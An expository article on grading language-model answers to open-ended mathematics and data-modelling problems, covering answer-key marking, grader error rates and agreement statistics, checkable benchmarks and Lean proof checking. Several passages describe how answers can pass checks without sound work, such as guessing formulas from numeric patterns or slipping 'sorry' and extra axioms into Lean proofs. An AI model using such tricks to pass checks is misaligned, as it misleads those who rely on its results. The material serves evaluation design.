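# Checking language-model answers to problems with no single correct result, in theorem proving and data modelling

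## Why a proof or a data model has no answer key

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Researchers compare such models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. In most mathematics benchmarks, a program compares the model's answer with a stored correct answer, called a reference answer. This works for a sum but not for an open-ended problem, which has many acceptable answers or none that all competent judges accept. Proving a theorem and building a statistical model of a data set are both open-ended problems.

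### How marking with a reference answer works

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 school competition problems that illustrates grading with an answer key. In one problem, Tom owns six marbles. Three are yellow and look the same, and the others are red, green and blue. The solver must count the different pairs he could pick, and the answer is 7. A model can write reasoning of any length, but it must put its final answer in a designated box, and the grading program reads only the box.

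The simplest comparison is exact match, character by character. It works on MATH because the benchmark's makers put the reference answers into one format, with probabilities as simplified fractions and polynomials in decreasing degree. The program also ignores spaces and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. Other marking programs add a numerical tolerance. In *Min-k Sampling* (2026), the program first compares the two strings and, if they differ, reads both as decimal numbers and accepts a very small difference. A third comparison is the equivalence check, in which computer algebra software tests whether two expressions are mathematically equal. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported that such a check raised the measured score on MATH by about 1%, because some correct answers from the model were no longer marked wrong.

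Answers in words need a looser check. In answer matching, a second language model reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. On MATH questions, a small matcher scored 0.97 for agreement with rule-based marking, where 1 is perfect. A far larger model that judged the replies without seeing the reference answer scored 0.72. Multiple choice is the usual alternative, but its options reveal information about the answer. A model that Chandak and colleagues trained on the options alone, without the questions, picked the right option 41% of the time on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%.

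Checking answers against a key is popular because, once the key exists, marking costs very little and needs no human. Gupta and Joshi (2026) give both reasons in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of marking errors, and add a third, the common assumption that such checks are hard to game. Using a language model as the matcher adds little cost. Chandak and colleagues found that, over 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer replies when they can see options. Developers also use the same checks in training, where they reward a model each time its answer passes.

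A marker can pass a wrong answer (false acceptance) or fail a right one (false rejection). Programs that follow fixed rules mostly make the second error. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used ones and found that over 99% of the answers they passed were right, but that on average they failed 14% of the right answers. They failed a larger share of right answers when the answers came from stronger models.

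Many of these failures have trivial causes. *TinyV* (2025) lists one right answer that failed because the model wrote "2x" where the key had "2 x", and another that failed because it lacked a plus sign before an infinity symbol. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and fed them to four marking programs, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, depending on the program. A full stop after a correct expression could make it fail. One program also accepted 10,001 where the key had 10,000, because it tolerated a relative difference of one part in 10,000.

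Better software can repair most of that. The next two cases are different, because no amount of work on the comparison would help.

### Two requests without a key

For example, a language model might be asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes (whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves). *Euclid's theorem on the infinitude of primes* (Meštrović, 2012) gives Euclid's proof in modern form. The proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. Some prime divides the result. That prime cannot be on the list, because every prime on the list divides the product, and if it also divided the product plus 1, it would have to divide the difference, which is 1. So every finite list leaves out a prime.

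Christian Goldbach sent Leonhard Euler a different proof in 1730. It uses the Fermat numbers F(n) = 2^(2^n) + 1, which begin 3, 5, 17, 257. Each of them after the first is 2 more than the product of all the earlier ones:

F(m) − 2 = F(0) × F(1) × … × F(m−1)

Subtracting 2 from a Fermat number F(m) gives the product of all earlier Fermat numbers. For example, 17 − 2 = 3 × 5. Suppose a prime divides both F(m) and some earlier Fermat number. Then it also divides the product, and hence the difference between F(m) and the product, which is 2. But Fermat numbers are odd, so no such prime exists. Therefore no two Fermat numbers share a prime factor, and since the sequence never ends, picking one prime factor from each gives infinitely many primes.

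If the stored reference answer were Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, a program that compared text would reject Goldbach's valid proof of the same theorem. A program that compared only the final line would pass anyone who copied the conclusion from the question. A false proof can also closely resemble the reference. A student might follow Euclid but claim that the product of the first few primes, plus 1, is always prime, which is false because 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509. Storing more proofs would reduce the problem but not remove it. Meštrović's survey collects 183, counting proofs for special families of primes, and a new valid proof need not resemble any of them.

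A request to model what drives house prices can have more than one correct answer, because it doesn't specify which comparison the client wants to make. *Lesson 15 Regression*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, uses 128 house sales from three neighbourhoods of Ames, Iowa. A straight line fitted to price against floor area gives $70 for each extra square foot. Adding neighbourhood to the model lowers the figure to $46. Average prices range from about $110,000 in the cheapest neighbourhood to $159,000 in the most expensive, where the average house is only 164 square feet larger, so the first model counts some of the value of location as value of floor space. The chapter treats both fits as right answers to different questions. A buyer comparing two houses without knowing their locations should use $70, and a buyer comparing two houses in the same neighbourhood should use $46.

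Nor does the choice end there. Pardoe (2008), in *Modeling Home Prices Using Realtor Data*, analysed 76 homes in Eugene, Oregon, and set out the judgement calls along the way:

- A half-bathroom counted as 0.1 of a bathroom, because buyers value it far less than a full one.
- The model got a squared term for age, since very old and very new homes both sold at a premium.
- Four of the six school districts became one group after a statistical test found no clear difference between them.
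- Garage size stayed in, although it missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The result was about $57 per square foot. These decisions are sensible, but another competent analyst could have made several of them differently. Larger tables allow even more choices. The documentation file *AmesHousing.txt* describes 2,930 sales with 82 columns, two of which only identify the record. If the model is meant to explain sale price, 79 candidate variables remain, and just deciding which to include gives 2^79 possible models, or about 6 × 10^23. Professionals often don't choose a single best model. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *The Effect of Zoning on Housing Prices* (2018), presented three versions of its model side by side for the same 52,177 sales. They explained 87.8%, 88.4% and 89.1% of the variation, and differences that small give little reason to call two of the versions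 wrong.

### Four situations

Open-ended problems differ in how much of the marking a machine can do, so it would be a mistake to group the primes and the houses together as "subjective". It helps to separate four situations.

Some problems have many right answers but an exact mechanical test. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), researchers dropped a condition from a theorem and asked a model for an object that makes the weakened statement false. Many different objects may work, so there is no single answer to match, but a program written for that theorem can test any of them. One of the researchers independently judged 177 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 173. Of 101 acceptances, 2 were wrong. In one of the disputed rejections, the weakened statement was still true and the model correctly replied that no counterexample existed, but the program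 marked this reply wrong because it didn't supply one. The quality of the test matters a lot, so reviewers for the combinatorics benchmark *ComBench* (2026) have to confirm that each program checks a class of valid objects and has not simply been fitted to the stored example. Proofs can also be tested mechanically once somebody writes them in the language of a proof assistant, software that checks every logical step.

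A mechanical test can still pass an answer that is logically correct but useless. In *Enumerate-Conjecture-Prove*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2025) discuss problems that call for all functions satisfying some inequality. "The set of all functions that satisfy the inequality" is a correct answer, but it only repeats the question. Sun and colleagues therefore required a simplified answer that does not echo the question, though the proof assistant they used does not enforce this.

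**Some problems have many right answers, and somebody has to read each one to check it.** The two proofs above, written in ordinary English, are examples. Competent readers will nearly always agree that both are valid, but they have to follow the argument to find out. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024), a paper by mathematicians and AI researchers, criticises benchmarks in ordinary language because they check a final answer, use an imperfect model as marker, or offer no automatic marking. Checking the final answer can miss bad reasoning. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a language model audited the reasoning in 105 solutions to science questions that had already passed an automatic step-by-step check. It rejected 34, of which 25 had reached the answer in the key. No human checked the model's audit, so these 25 are suspected cases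 of bad reasoning behind a correct answer, and the true number could be quite different.

**Answers that a program can score, with no known best.** Suppose the client with the house sales only wants good price predictions. A program can score any model by its errors on held-out data, which are sales that the model builder never saw. The score is objective, but nobody knows the best attainable score. Pardoe's final model explained 58.8% of the variation in the prices used to fit it. The rest may come from things the table leaves out, such as a house's condition or landscaping, or a better model might explain more of it. Nobody can tell which from the score alone. The score can be used to rank submissions, but anyone who wants a pass mark has to set it themselves.

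Competent people can reach different answers to some questions, such as "What drives prices?", because analysts have to decide what the question means before they can fit a model. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) describes a broader class of tasks whose goals or success criteria are underspecified or inherently subjective. Evaluators may be tempted to score whatever a program can check. Zhou and Shbita tested this approach on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether replies obey formatting instructions. A fake model that answered every prompt with "AAA" scored 17.55, compared with 19.72 for GPT-2, a real but very old language model.

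A single project can involve several of these kinds of problem. If a client wants predictions from a table of sales, the answers can be scored, but if the client wants an explanation of the same sales, the answer is open to dispute. An error in the code that fits the model is a mistake in either case.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Much of the hope for marking open-ended work depends on checking an answer being easier than finding it, which is often the case. Someone factoring 30,031 by hand could try the primes in order and would first succeed at the seventeenth, 59. Checking that 30,031 = 59 × 509 takes one multiplication.

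The marble problem is different because, without a key, the only obvious way to check the answer 7 is to count the pairs again, which is the whole problem. This probably explains much of the gap that Chandak and colleagues found between markers with a reference answer and markers without one, since a marker with the reference can skip the hardest step. For other tasks, a reference hinders checking. Suppose the task is to draw a network that contains a loop. Looking for a loop is quick, but matching the drawing against a stored network means testing whether the two have the same structure, which is a harder computation. (Chandak and colleagues, who give the example, call that problem NP-hard, but nobody has shown that it is.) Matching is also the wrong test, because many networks with loops have a very different structure from the stored one.

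A claim about every case is harder to check than a claim about one. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed delivery route, but confirming that no shorter route exists means ruling out all the others, either one by one or with a general argument. Similarly, a reviewer can rerun the house model's code in seconds, but the table may not show whether the analyst left out something that affects both the size and the price of houses in Ames.

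Checking can also get harder as the work gets better, because weak models make mistakes that are easy to see. Gupta and Joshi report that a grader without reference answers rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by a weak model, but only 17% of those written by a stronger one.

### Error rates, and what happens when right answers are rare

Two rates describe a marker's errors:

false acceptance rate = wrong answers passed ÷ all wrong answers

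false rejection rate = right answers failed ÷ all right answers

The false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate have different denominators, so a marker can do well on one and badly on the other. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, on 500 problems from MATH, a rule-based program had a false acceptance rate of zero and a false rejection rate of 10.4%. A language model doing the same job had a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false rejection rate of 16.2%.

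People who use a marker usually want a third number, the share of passed answers that are right. This depends on the marker and also on how many right answers there were to begin with. Call the share of right answers in the pool b, the false acceptance rate a and the false rejection rate r. Then:

share of passed answers that are right = b(1 − r) ÷ [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)a]

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 hard problems and gets 5% of them right, and a grader passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The grader passes 45 of the 50 right answers and 95 of the 950 wrong ones, so only 45 of the 140 passing answers, or about 32%, are right. If the model had gotten half the problems right, 90% of the answers passed by the same grader would have been right.

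Eliminating false rejections barely helps. If a grader passed all 50 right answers but still passed 10% of the wrong ones, only 34% of the answers it passed would be right. Cutting false acceptance from 10% to 1% instead would raise that share to about 83%. So for hard problems, where most attempts fail, the false acceptance rate matters more than the false rejection rate. A figure such as the 99% that Huang and colleagues measured also depends partly on the answers they tested, and it may not hold for harder questions.

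You can't see any of this from accuracy alone. The grader in the example gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, but a grader that failed every answer without reading it would be correct 95% of the time.

### Measuring agreement between graders

To compute error rates, somebody has to know which answers are right. When that takes judgement, researchers usually have two graders mark the same answers and measure how far they agree. Some agreement comes from luck, and kappa (also called Cohen's kappa) corrects for it:

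κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what two graders would get by handing out their usual numbers of passes and fails at random. Suppose two graders mark 100 proofs:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 40 | 10 |
| Grader A fails | 10 | 40 |

The two graders agree on 80 of 100 proofs, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each grader passes half the proofs. By chance, they would both pass 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the proofs and both fail another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

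Lopsided verdicts change the picture. Let both graders pass 80 proofs, and let each pass 10 that the other fails, so that they never fail the same proof. Observed agreement is still 0.8. But each grader now passes 90% of the proofs, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and kappa comes out at −0.11. The graders agree that most proofs are fine and have no common view about which ones are bad. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* reports a pattern of this sort, with high acceptance and a kappa near zero, and warns against reading a cause into it. At the other end, Huang and colleagues compared a language model's verdicts with human ones on 1,000 answers and got a kappa of 0.93, but there the model had the reference answer in front of it. (The scale in Chandak and colleagues' study is Scott's pi, a close relative that computes chance agreement from the two graders' pooled verdicts.)

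When graders give points, plain kappa treats a gap of one point and a gap of seven as equally bad. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size. For a scale with k grades, a pair of grades i and j gets the weight

w = (i − j)² ÷ (k − 1)²

and

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ chance weighted disagreement)

where each disagreement is the sum, over all pairs of grades, of the weight times the share of answers with that pair. Say the grades are 0, 1 and 2, and each grader gives them to 35, 30 and 35 of 100 proofs. The graders differ on 20 proofs. Plain kappa is 0.70 however those 20 disagreements fall. If all of them are one grade apart, each has weight 1/4, observed weighted disagreement is 0.05 against 0.35 by chance, and weighted kappa is 0.86. If all 20 are cases where one grader gave 0 and the other gave 2, it is 0.43. With only two grades,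 pass and fail, the weighted and plain versions are identical.

Neither version measures whether the graders are right. Two graders who overlook the same gap in a proof will agree perfectly about it. This is a practical concern with language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading models used as judges, whose errors overlapped so much that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

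## The case for asking only questions a program can check

Benchmark makers can avoid disagreements between graders by asking questions whose answers a program can check. Many hard mathematical questions have answers that can be tested this way in seconds. Such tests are inexpensive, anyone with the program can repeat them, and the result doesn't depend on who is marking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave another, practical reason in its *FrontierMath* announcement of January 2026. Checking a research paper takes a lot of labour, human experts make mistakes at it, and language models were not yet reliable enough to do it for advanced material. Epoch AI therefore looked for questions where nobody has to read a proof.

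### Asking for the result and skipping the proof

The simplest method is to take a theorem and turn it into a question by hiding its result. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025), in *RealMath*, used language models to do this with research papers. One of their examples is a theorem that, for even n, n²/4 + 1 orderings of the numbers 1 to n are "shallow", "123-avoiding" and "centrosymmetric". The model's answer is checked against this formula, and no proof is required. In 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, correctly answered 49% of the questions from mathematics papers.

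The original FrontierMath benchmark applies the idea to harder problems. Mathematicians wrote several hundred of them, and the hardest group, Tier 4, is research-level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression.

Models have little room left to improve on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026 and that Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% by June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the model of that name, released in September. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has seen many of the problems, which is a reason for some caution. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no sign that this had helped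 the earlier GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't have. With so few problems, the gap was not statistically significant.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers in its questions so that the checker doesn't have to match equivalent formulas. One physicist's question asked for the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into photons inside a solid. The test version adds two axion masses, a refractive index and other values, so the answer is a pair of numbers. The benchmark has 50 unpublished problems, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Both models had web access, and each took the test only once, so the three-problem gap could be partly luck.

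### Asking for an object

*MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects 126 competition problems. Each has many correct answers, and a program can check exactly whether a given answer is correct. One problem is to find a matrix (a table of numbers) with n rows and n columns, zeros on the main diagonal and positive numbers everywhere else. The matrix must also have rank 3, meaning that three of its rows, and no fewer, are enough to produce all the others by scaling and adding.

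The checking program runs four tests and stops at the first failure:

1. The matrix has n rows and n columns.
2. Every diagonal entry is zero.
3. Every other entry is positive.
4. The rank is at most 3.

An obvious first attempt has 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. It passes three tests and fails the last, because with n = 10 its rank is 10. A better idea is to put (i − j)² in row i and column j. For n = 4 this gives:

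```
0  1  4  9
1  0  1  4
4  1  0  1
9  4  1  0
```

Since (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j², every row is a combination of three fixed rows: all ones, the column numbers, and the squares of the column numbers. The rank therefore can't exceed 3, whatever n is. In the small matrix, row 1 minus three times row 2 plus three times row 3 gives exactly row 4. The program uses none of this reasoning and accepts the matrix after computing its rank.

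The question requires rank 3, while the program accepts any rank up to 3. This difference is harmless because the rank can't be below 3. For any three rows and the three columns with the same indices, the determinant of the block is a sum of two products of positive entries, so it can't be zero. Someone has to know this before trusting the shorter test.

A model might have memorised one matrix, so Balunović and colleagues also test it on the same problem for several values of n. The best model in 2025 solved 54% of the benchmark.

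Objects are also harder to guess than formulas. In a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, the solver must find the smallest possible number of "uphill paths" on an n × n board filled with numbers. Another benchmark accepts the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1, while MathConstruct requires an actual board that reaches the minimum, which is 25 paths on a 4 × 4 board. That board proves that 25 is possible but not that 24 is impossible, and the checker doesn't require a proof of the second part.

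### Open problems with a test

The same kind of program can check solutions to problems that nobody has solved yet. Epoch AI's second benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains only problems of this kind. One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular group of symmetries, known as M23. A program can quickly test a proposed polynomial, but mathematicians had tried and failed to find one that works. Another was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can test all 222,778 pairs of rows.

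If a problem asks for a method that works for every whole number, the checking program runs the submitted algorithm on large unsolved cases that brute-force search couldn't reach. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes passing this test as strong evidence that the algorithm works, but not a proof.

This is the most attractive version of the approach because no stored answer can leak into a model's training data, and a pass is usually a mathematical discovery. By the end of July 2026 the set had 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* change log records August solutions to the M23 and Hadamard problems. It credits the Hadamard matrix provisionally to AI and the M23 polynomial to humans, although one of the people who found the polynomial said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. The checker can't settle who had the idea, because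 it tests only the polynomial. Solved problems leave the set, so Epoch AI doesn't publish a percentage score.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 the Jacobian conjecture, a famous conjecture about polynomial maps that take several complex numbers and return equally many, turned out to have an answer of this kind. The Jacobian determinant is a formula built from a map's rates of change. If it is a constant other than zero, then close to any point the map sends different inputs to different outputs. According to the conjecture, such a map must also be reversible as a whole by another polynomial map.

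As Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, record, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on July 20, and credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map sends (x, y, z) to (A, B, C), where:

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

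C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Computer algebra software confirms that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. All that remains is to find two inputs with the same output. At (0, 0, −1/4) nearly everything vanishes, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so:

A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

B = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The outputs are the same, so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false for three variables. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Finding the map is harder. Tao points out that 1,299 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, far more than anyone could expect by chance, and he thinks a brute-force search would very probably have failed.

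The check was this easy because the conjecture was false. If it had been true, mathematicians would have needed a proof, since no single map could have shown it. The two-variable version is still open, and if it is true, a program that checks proposed counterexamples will never accept one.

### What the filter leaves out

Most new mathematical results are not counterexamples. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. Most of the rest were general proofs.

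Zhang and colleagues' filter is stricter still. From one batch of about 4,000 papers they extracted 14,747 theorems, of which a language model judged 407 to have a single exact answer. After they removed trivial questions, 280 remained, or 1.9% of the theorems. The filter excludes inequalities, because a model might reply with a weaker bound that is also true, or a stronger one that nobody has checked. It also excludes theorems that establish that something exists without identifying it. A proof that P ≠ NP would settle probably the most famous open question in computer science, but it would fail the filter because all the interest is in the proof.

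Epoch AI acknowledges that its set of open problems leans towards combinatorics and number theory, and that it mostly leaves out theory-building because the problems ask for concrete objects or algorithms. The checking programs can confirm that an object has the right properties but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that the checker could accept.

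Models may also be unusually good at the kind of problem that passes the filter. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems and required a proof or disproof written for a proof assistant. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, compared with 98% on Tier 4, and the other four systems scored zero. The Tier 4 problems had already been solved, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the filter's effect, but it is a reason not to read 98% as a score for mathematics in general.

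Physics has a similar gap. Chandra and colleagues note that calculations with checkable answers come late in research, after someone has built a theory and chosen a question to answer with it.

### Right answers without a sound argument

A model can earn full marks on the orderings question without proving anything. It could write a short program to count the orderings for n = 2, 4 and 6, get 2, 5 and 10, and notice that these are 1² + 1, 2² + 1 and 3² + 1. It could then guess the correct formula from the pattern. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that numerical agreement alone does not show that an analytical argument is valid.

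Invalid reasoning can probably produce a correct answer too, as the 25 suspected cases in the audit of science solutions suggest. Zhang and colleagues found a different kind of evidence when they removed the surrounding text from questions based on computer science papers, which left some symbols undefined. OpenAI's o4-mini still got 21.6% right, compared with 42.3% when it had the text. Zhang and colleagues think models can often infer what the notation means, which is plausible, but a model that does this is at least partly guessing.

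Sometimes a model reasons correctly, but the question is easier than its author thought. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint.

How much the model's reasoning matters depends on the question. A correct formula is little evidence that the model could prove it, but the Jacobian counterexample would be just as valid if Claude Fable had found it through a series of mistakes.

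### When the key is wrong

Faulty answer keys have done more measurable damage. In a small example, the orderings question as printed in Zhang and colleagues' introduction is missing the word "shallow". For n = 4, six orderings meet the other two conditions: 2143, 2413, 3142, 3412, 4231 and 4321. All but 3412 are shallow, and the formula in the key gives 5. A model that correctly answered the printed question would be marked wrong. To match the key, it would have to work out the intended question from the rest of the paper.

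Expert authors make mistakes as well. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. It corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. If the faults in all 19 had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old version of Tier 4.

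In TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had written the problems, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. In each case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort its results more as models improve. Suppose 10 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong. A model that truly solves 30% of the problems will be marked wrong on about 73, and only 3 of those will be right answers that the key rejects. A model that solves 90% will be marked wrong on about 19, and 9 of those will be right answers. Near the top of the scale, the recorded failures largely reflect errors in the key.

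Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found this pattern when physicists audited six benchmarks. On three that draw on public exercises and exams, the reviewers blamed the benchmark or its marking program for 148 of 152 apparent errors, and the model for 4. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after correction. That corrected score is probably too high, because the reviewers checked only questions the model had failed on every attempt in a separate run and dropped the faulty ones, so any faulty question it had passed stayed in. CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter physics, provides better evidence because the reviewers kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. The model's score there rose from 61% to 87%.

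If the model has to produce an object, a program can check it without a stored answer, but the program can still be wrong. In July 2026 Epoch AI dropped two open problems because their checkers would have missed too many correct solutions. One was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once. In January, Epoch AI had used that problem as its example of one whose solution would be a breakthrough.

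## The case for proof assistants

Each of Epoch AI's open problems needs its own checking program, and a mistake in that program can invalidate the problem. A proof assistant applies the same checker to every theorem, once somebody has written the statement and the proof as code. It also works for results that produce no object to test, such as a proof that an equation has no solutions.

Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Other proof assistants include Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light.

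### How Lean checks a proof it has never seen

In many programming languages every expression has a type. The type of 4 is "whole number", the type of "cat" is "text", and the compiler rejects a program that uses one where the other belongs. Lean extends the idea to mathematics. The statement of a theorem is a type, and a proof of the theorem is an expression (called a term) of that type. A program checks the proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the statement.

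Here is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, with a proof:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨k, hk⟩, ⟨m, hm⟩ => ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It takes two whole numbers a and b, assumes that a is twice some k and b is twice some m, and concludes that a + b is twice some n. The rest is the proof. To prove that a suitable n exists, the author has to supply a number paired with a proof that it works. The code takes k and m from the two assumptions and uses k + m as n. It then proves a + b = 2(k + m) by replacing a with 2k and b with 2m and multiplying out the bracket.

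The command `rw` is a tactic, a small program that writes part of the term for the author. A bug in a tactic does little harm, because the kernel still checks the finished term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with only what is needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. If the author had offered k × m instead of k + m, the second half of the pair would have to prove that 2k + 2m = 2km, which fails for k = 1 and m = 2. No tactic could build a term of that type, and the kernel would reject any term incorrectly claimed to have it.

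The kernel never needs a reference proof. Another author could offer m + k and add a step that swaps the order, and the kernel would accept that too. Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that the kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Euclid's and Goldbach's proofs would both pass once somebody had written them in Lean.

An author can still cheat by assuming the result. Lean lets people write the placeholder `sorry` where a proof should be, so that they can write a long argument out of order. It also lets them declare new axioms, including the theorem itself. The command `#print axioms` exposes both tricks by listing every axiom that a proof relies on, directly or indirectly. As *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* points out, `sorry` is itself a term, so it appears in the list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. One makes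 two statements equal if each implies the other, one allows a choice of element from any non-empty collection, and one lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal.

Lean rejects many correct proofs because proofs written for people leave out steps that readers can fill in. Somebody has to supply those steps before Lean's kernel will accept the proof. Until recently, this was the main objection to using proof assistants.

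### Why its supporters want it

Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to pack equal spheres, cares most about the consistency and reliability of mathematics. A formal proof is checked down to the foundations, which human referees never do. Anthropic gives the standard example of what can go wrong without this check. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

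De Moura's argument is more about AI. In one talk, he describes how Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon settled a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered $1,000, using a Lean proof that ChatGPT wrote. He adds on a slide that "an AI said so" is not mathematics without the verifier.

The arithmetic of error rates supports de Moura. When right answers are rare, most of the answers an ordinary grader passes can be wrong. A checker with a false acceptance rate of zero would pass only right answers, even if the model solved just one problem in 1,000, so its users wouldn't need to know how reliable the model was.

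Formal proofs used to take a huge amount of work. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. Autoformalization, in which an AI model reads ordinary mathematics and writes the formal version, has very quickly reduced that work. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. By March Math Inc. had finished a formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions. It ran to about 500,000 lines, later pruned to 200,000. In May a group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 textbooks.

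### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of it in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, over five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents' achievement was translating a published version of Wiles's argument into Lean, not devising the mathematics.

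Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent picks a statement and may prove it by assuming simpler ones, which then become tasks for other agents. Lean compiles each proof using only the statements it relies on, not their proofs, so many agents can work at once without having to understand the whole project.

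Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, Claude approved a false lemma because it had cancelled a map on the wrong side of an equation, then changed its mind when another agent objected. The proof assistant's kernel wouldn't have accepted a proof of the lemma, so this kind of review mainly prevents wasted effort.

Each "proved" mark on the platform covered only one statement, so Anthropic's team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source as one project. The build would have failed if the final theorem relied on anything beyond the three standard axioms. The team then ran two outside tools. The first, comparator, takes a file of fixed statements with the proofs missing and confirms that a solution proves exactly those statements. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* illustrates this with a file that requires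 a number and a proof that the number is larger than 37. The sample solution is 38, but 39 would also work. The second tool, nanoda, is an independent version of Lean's kernel in a different programming language, and it accepted every declaration.

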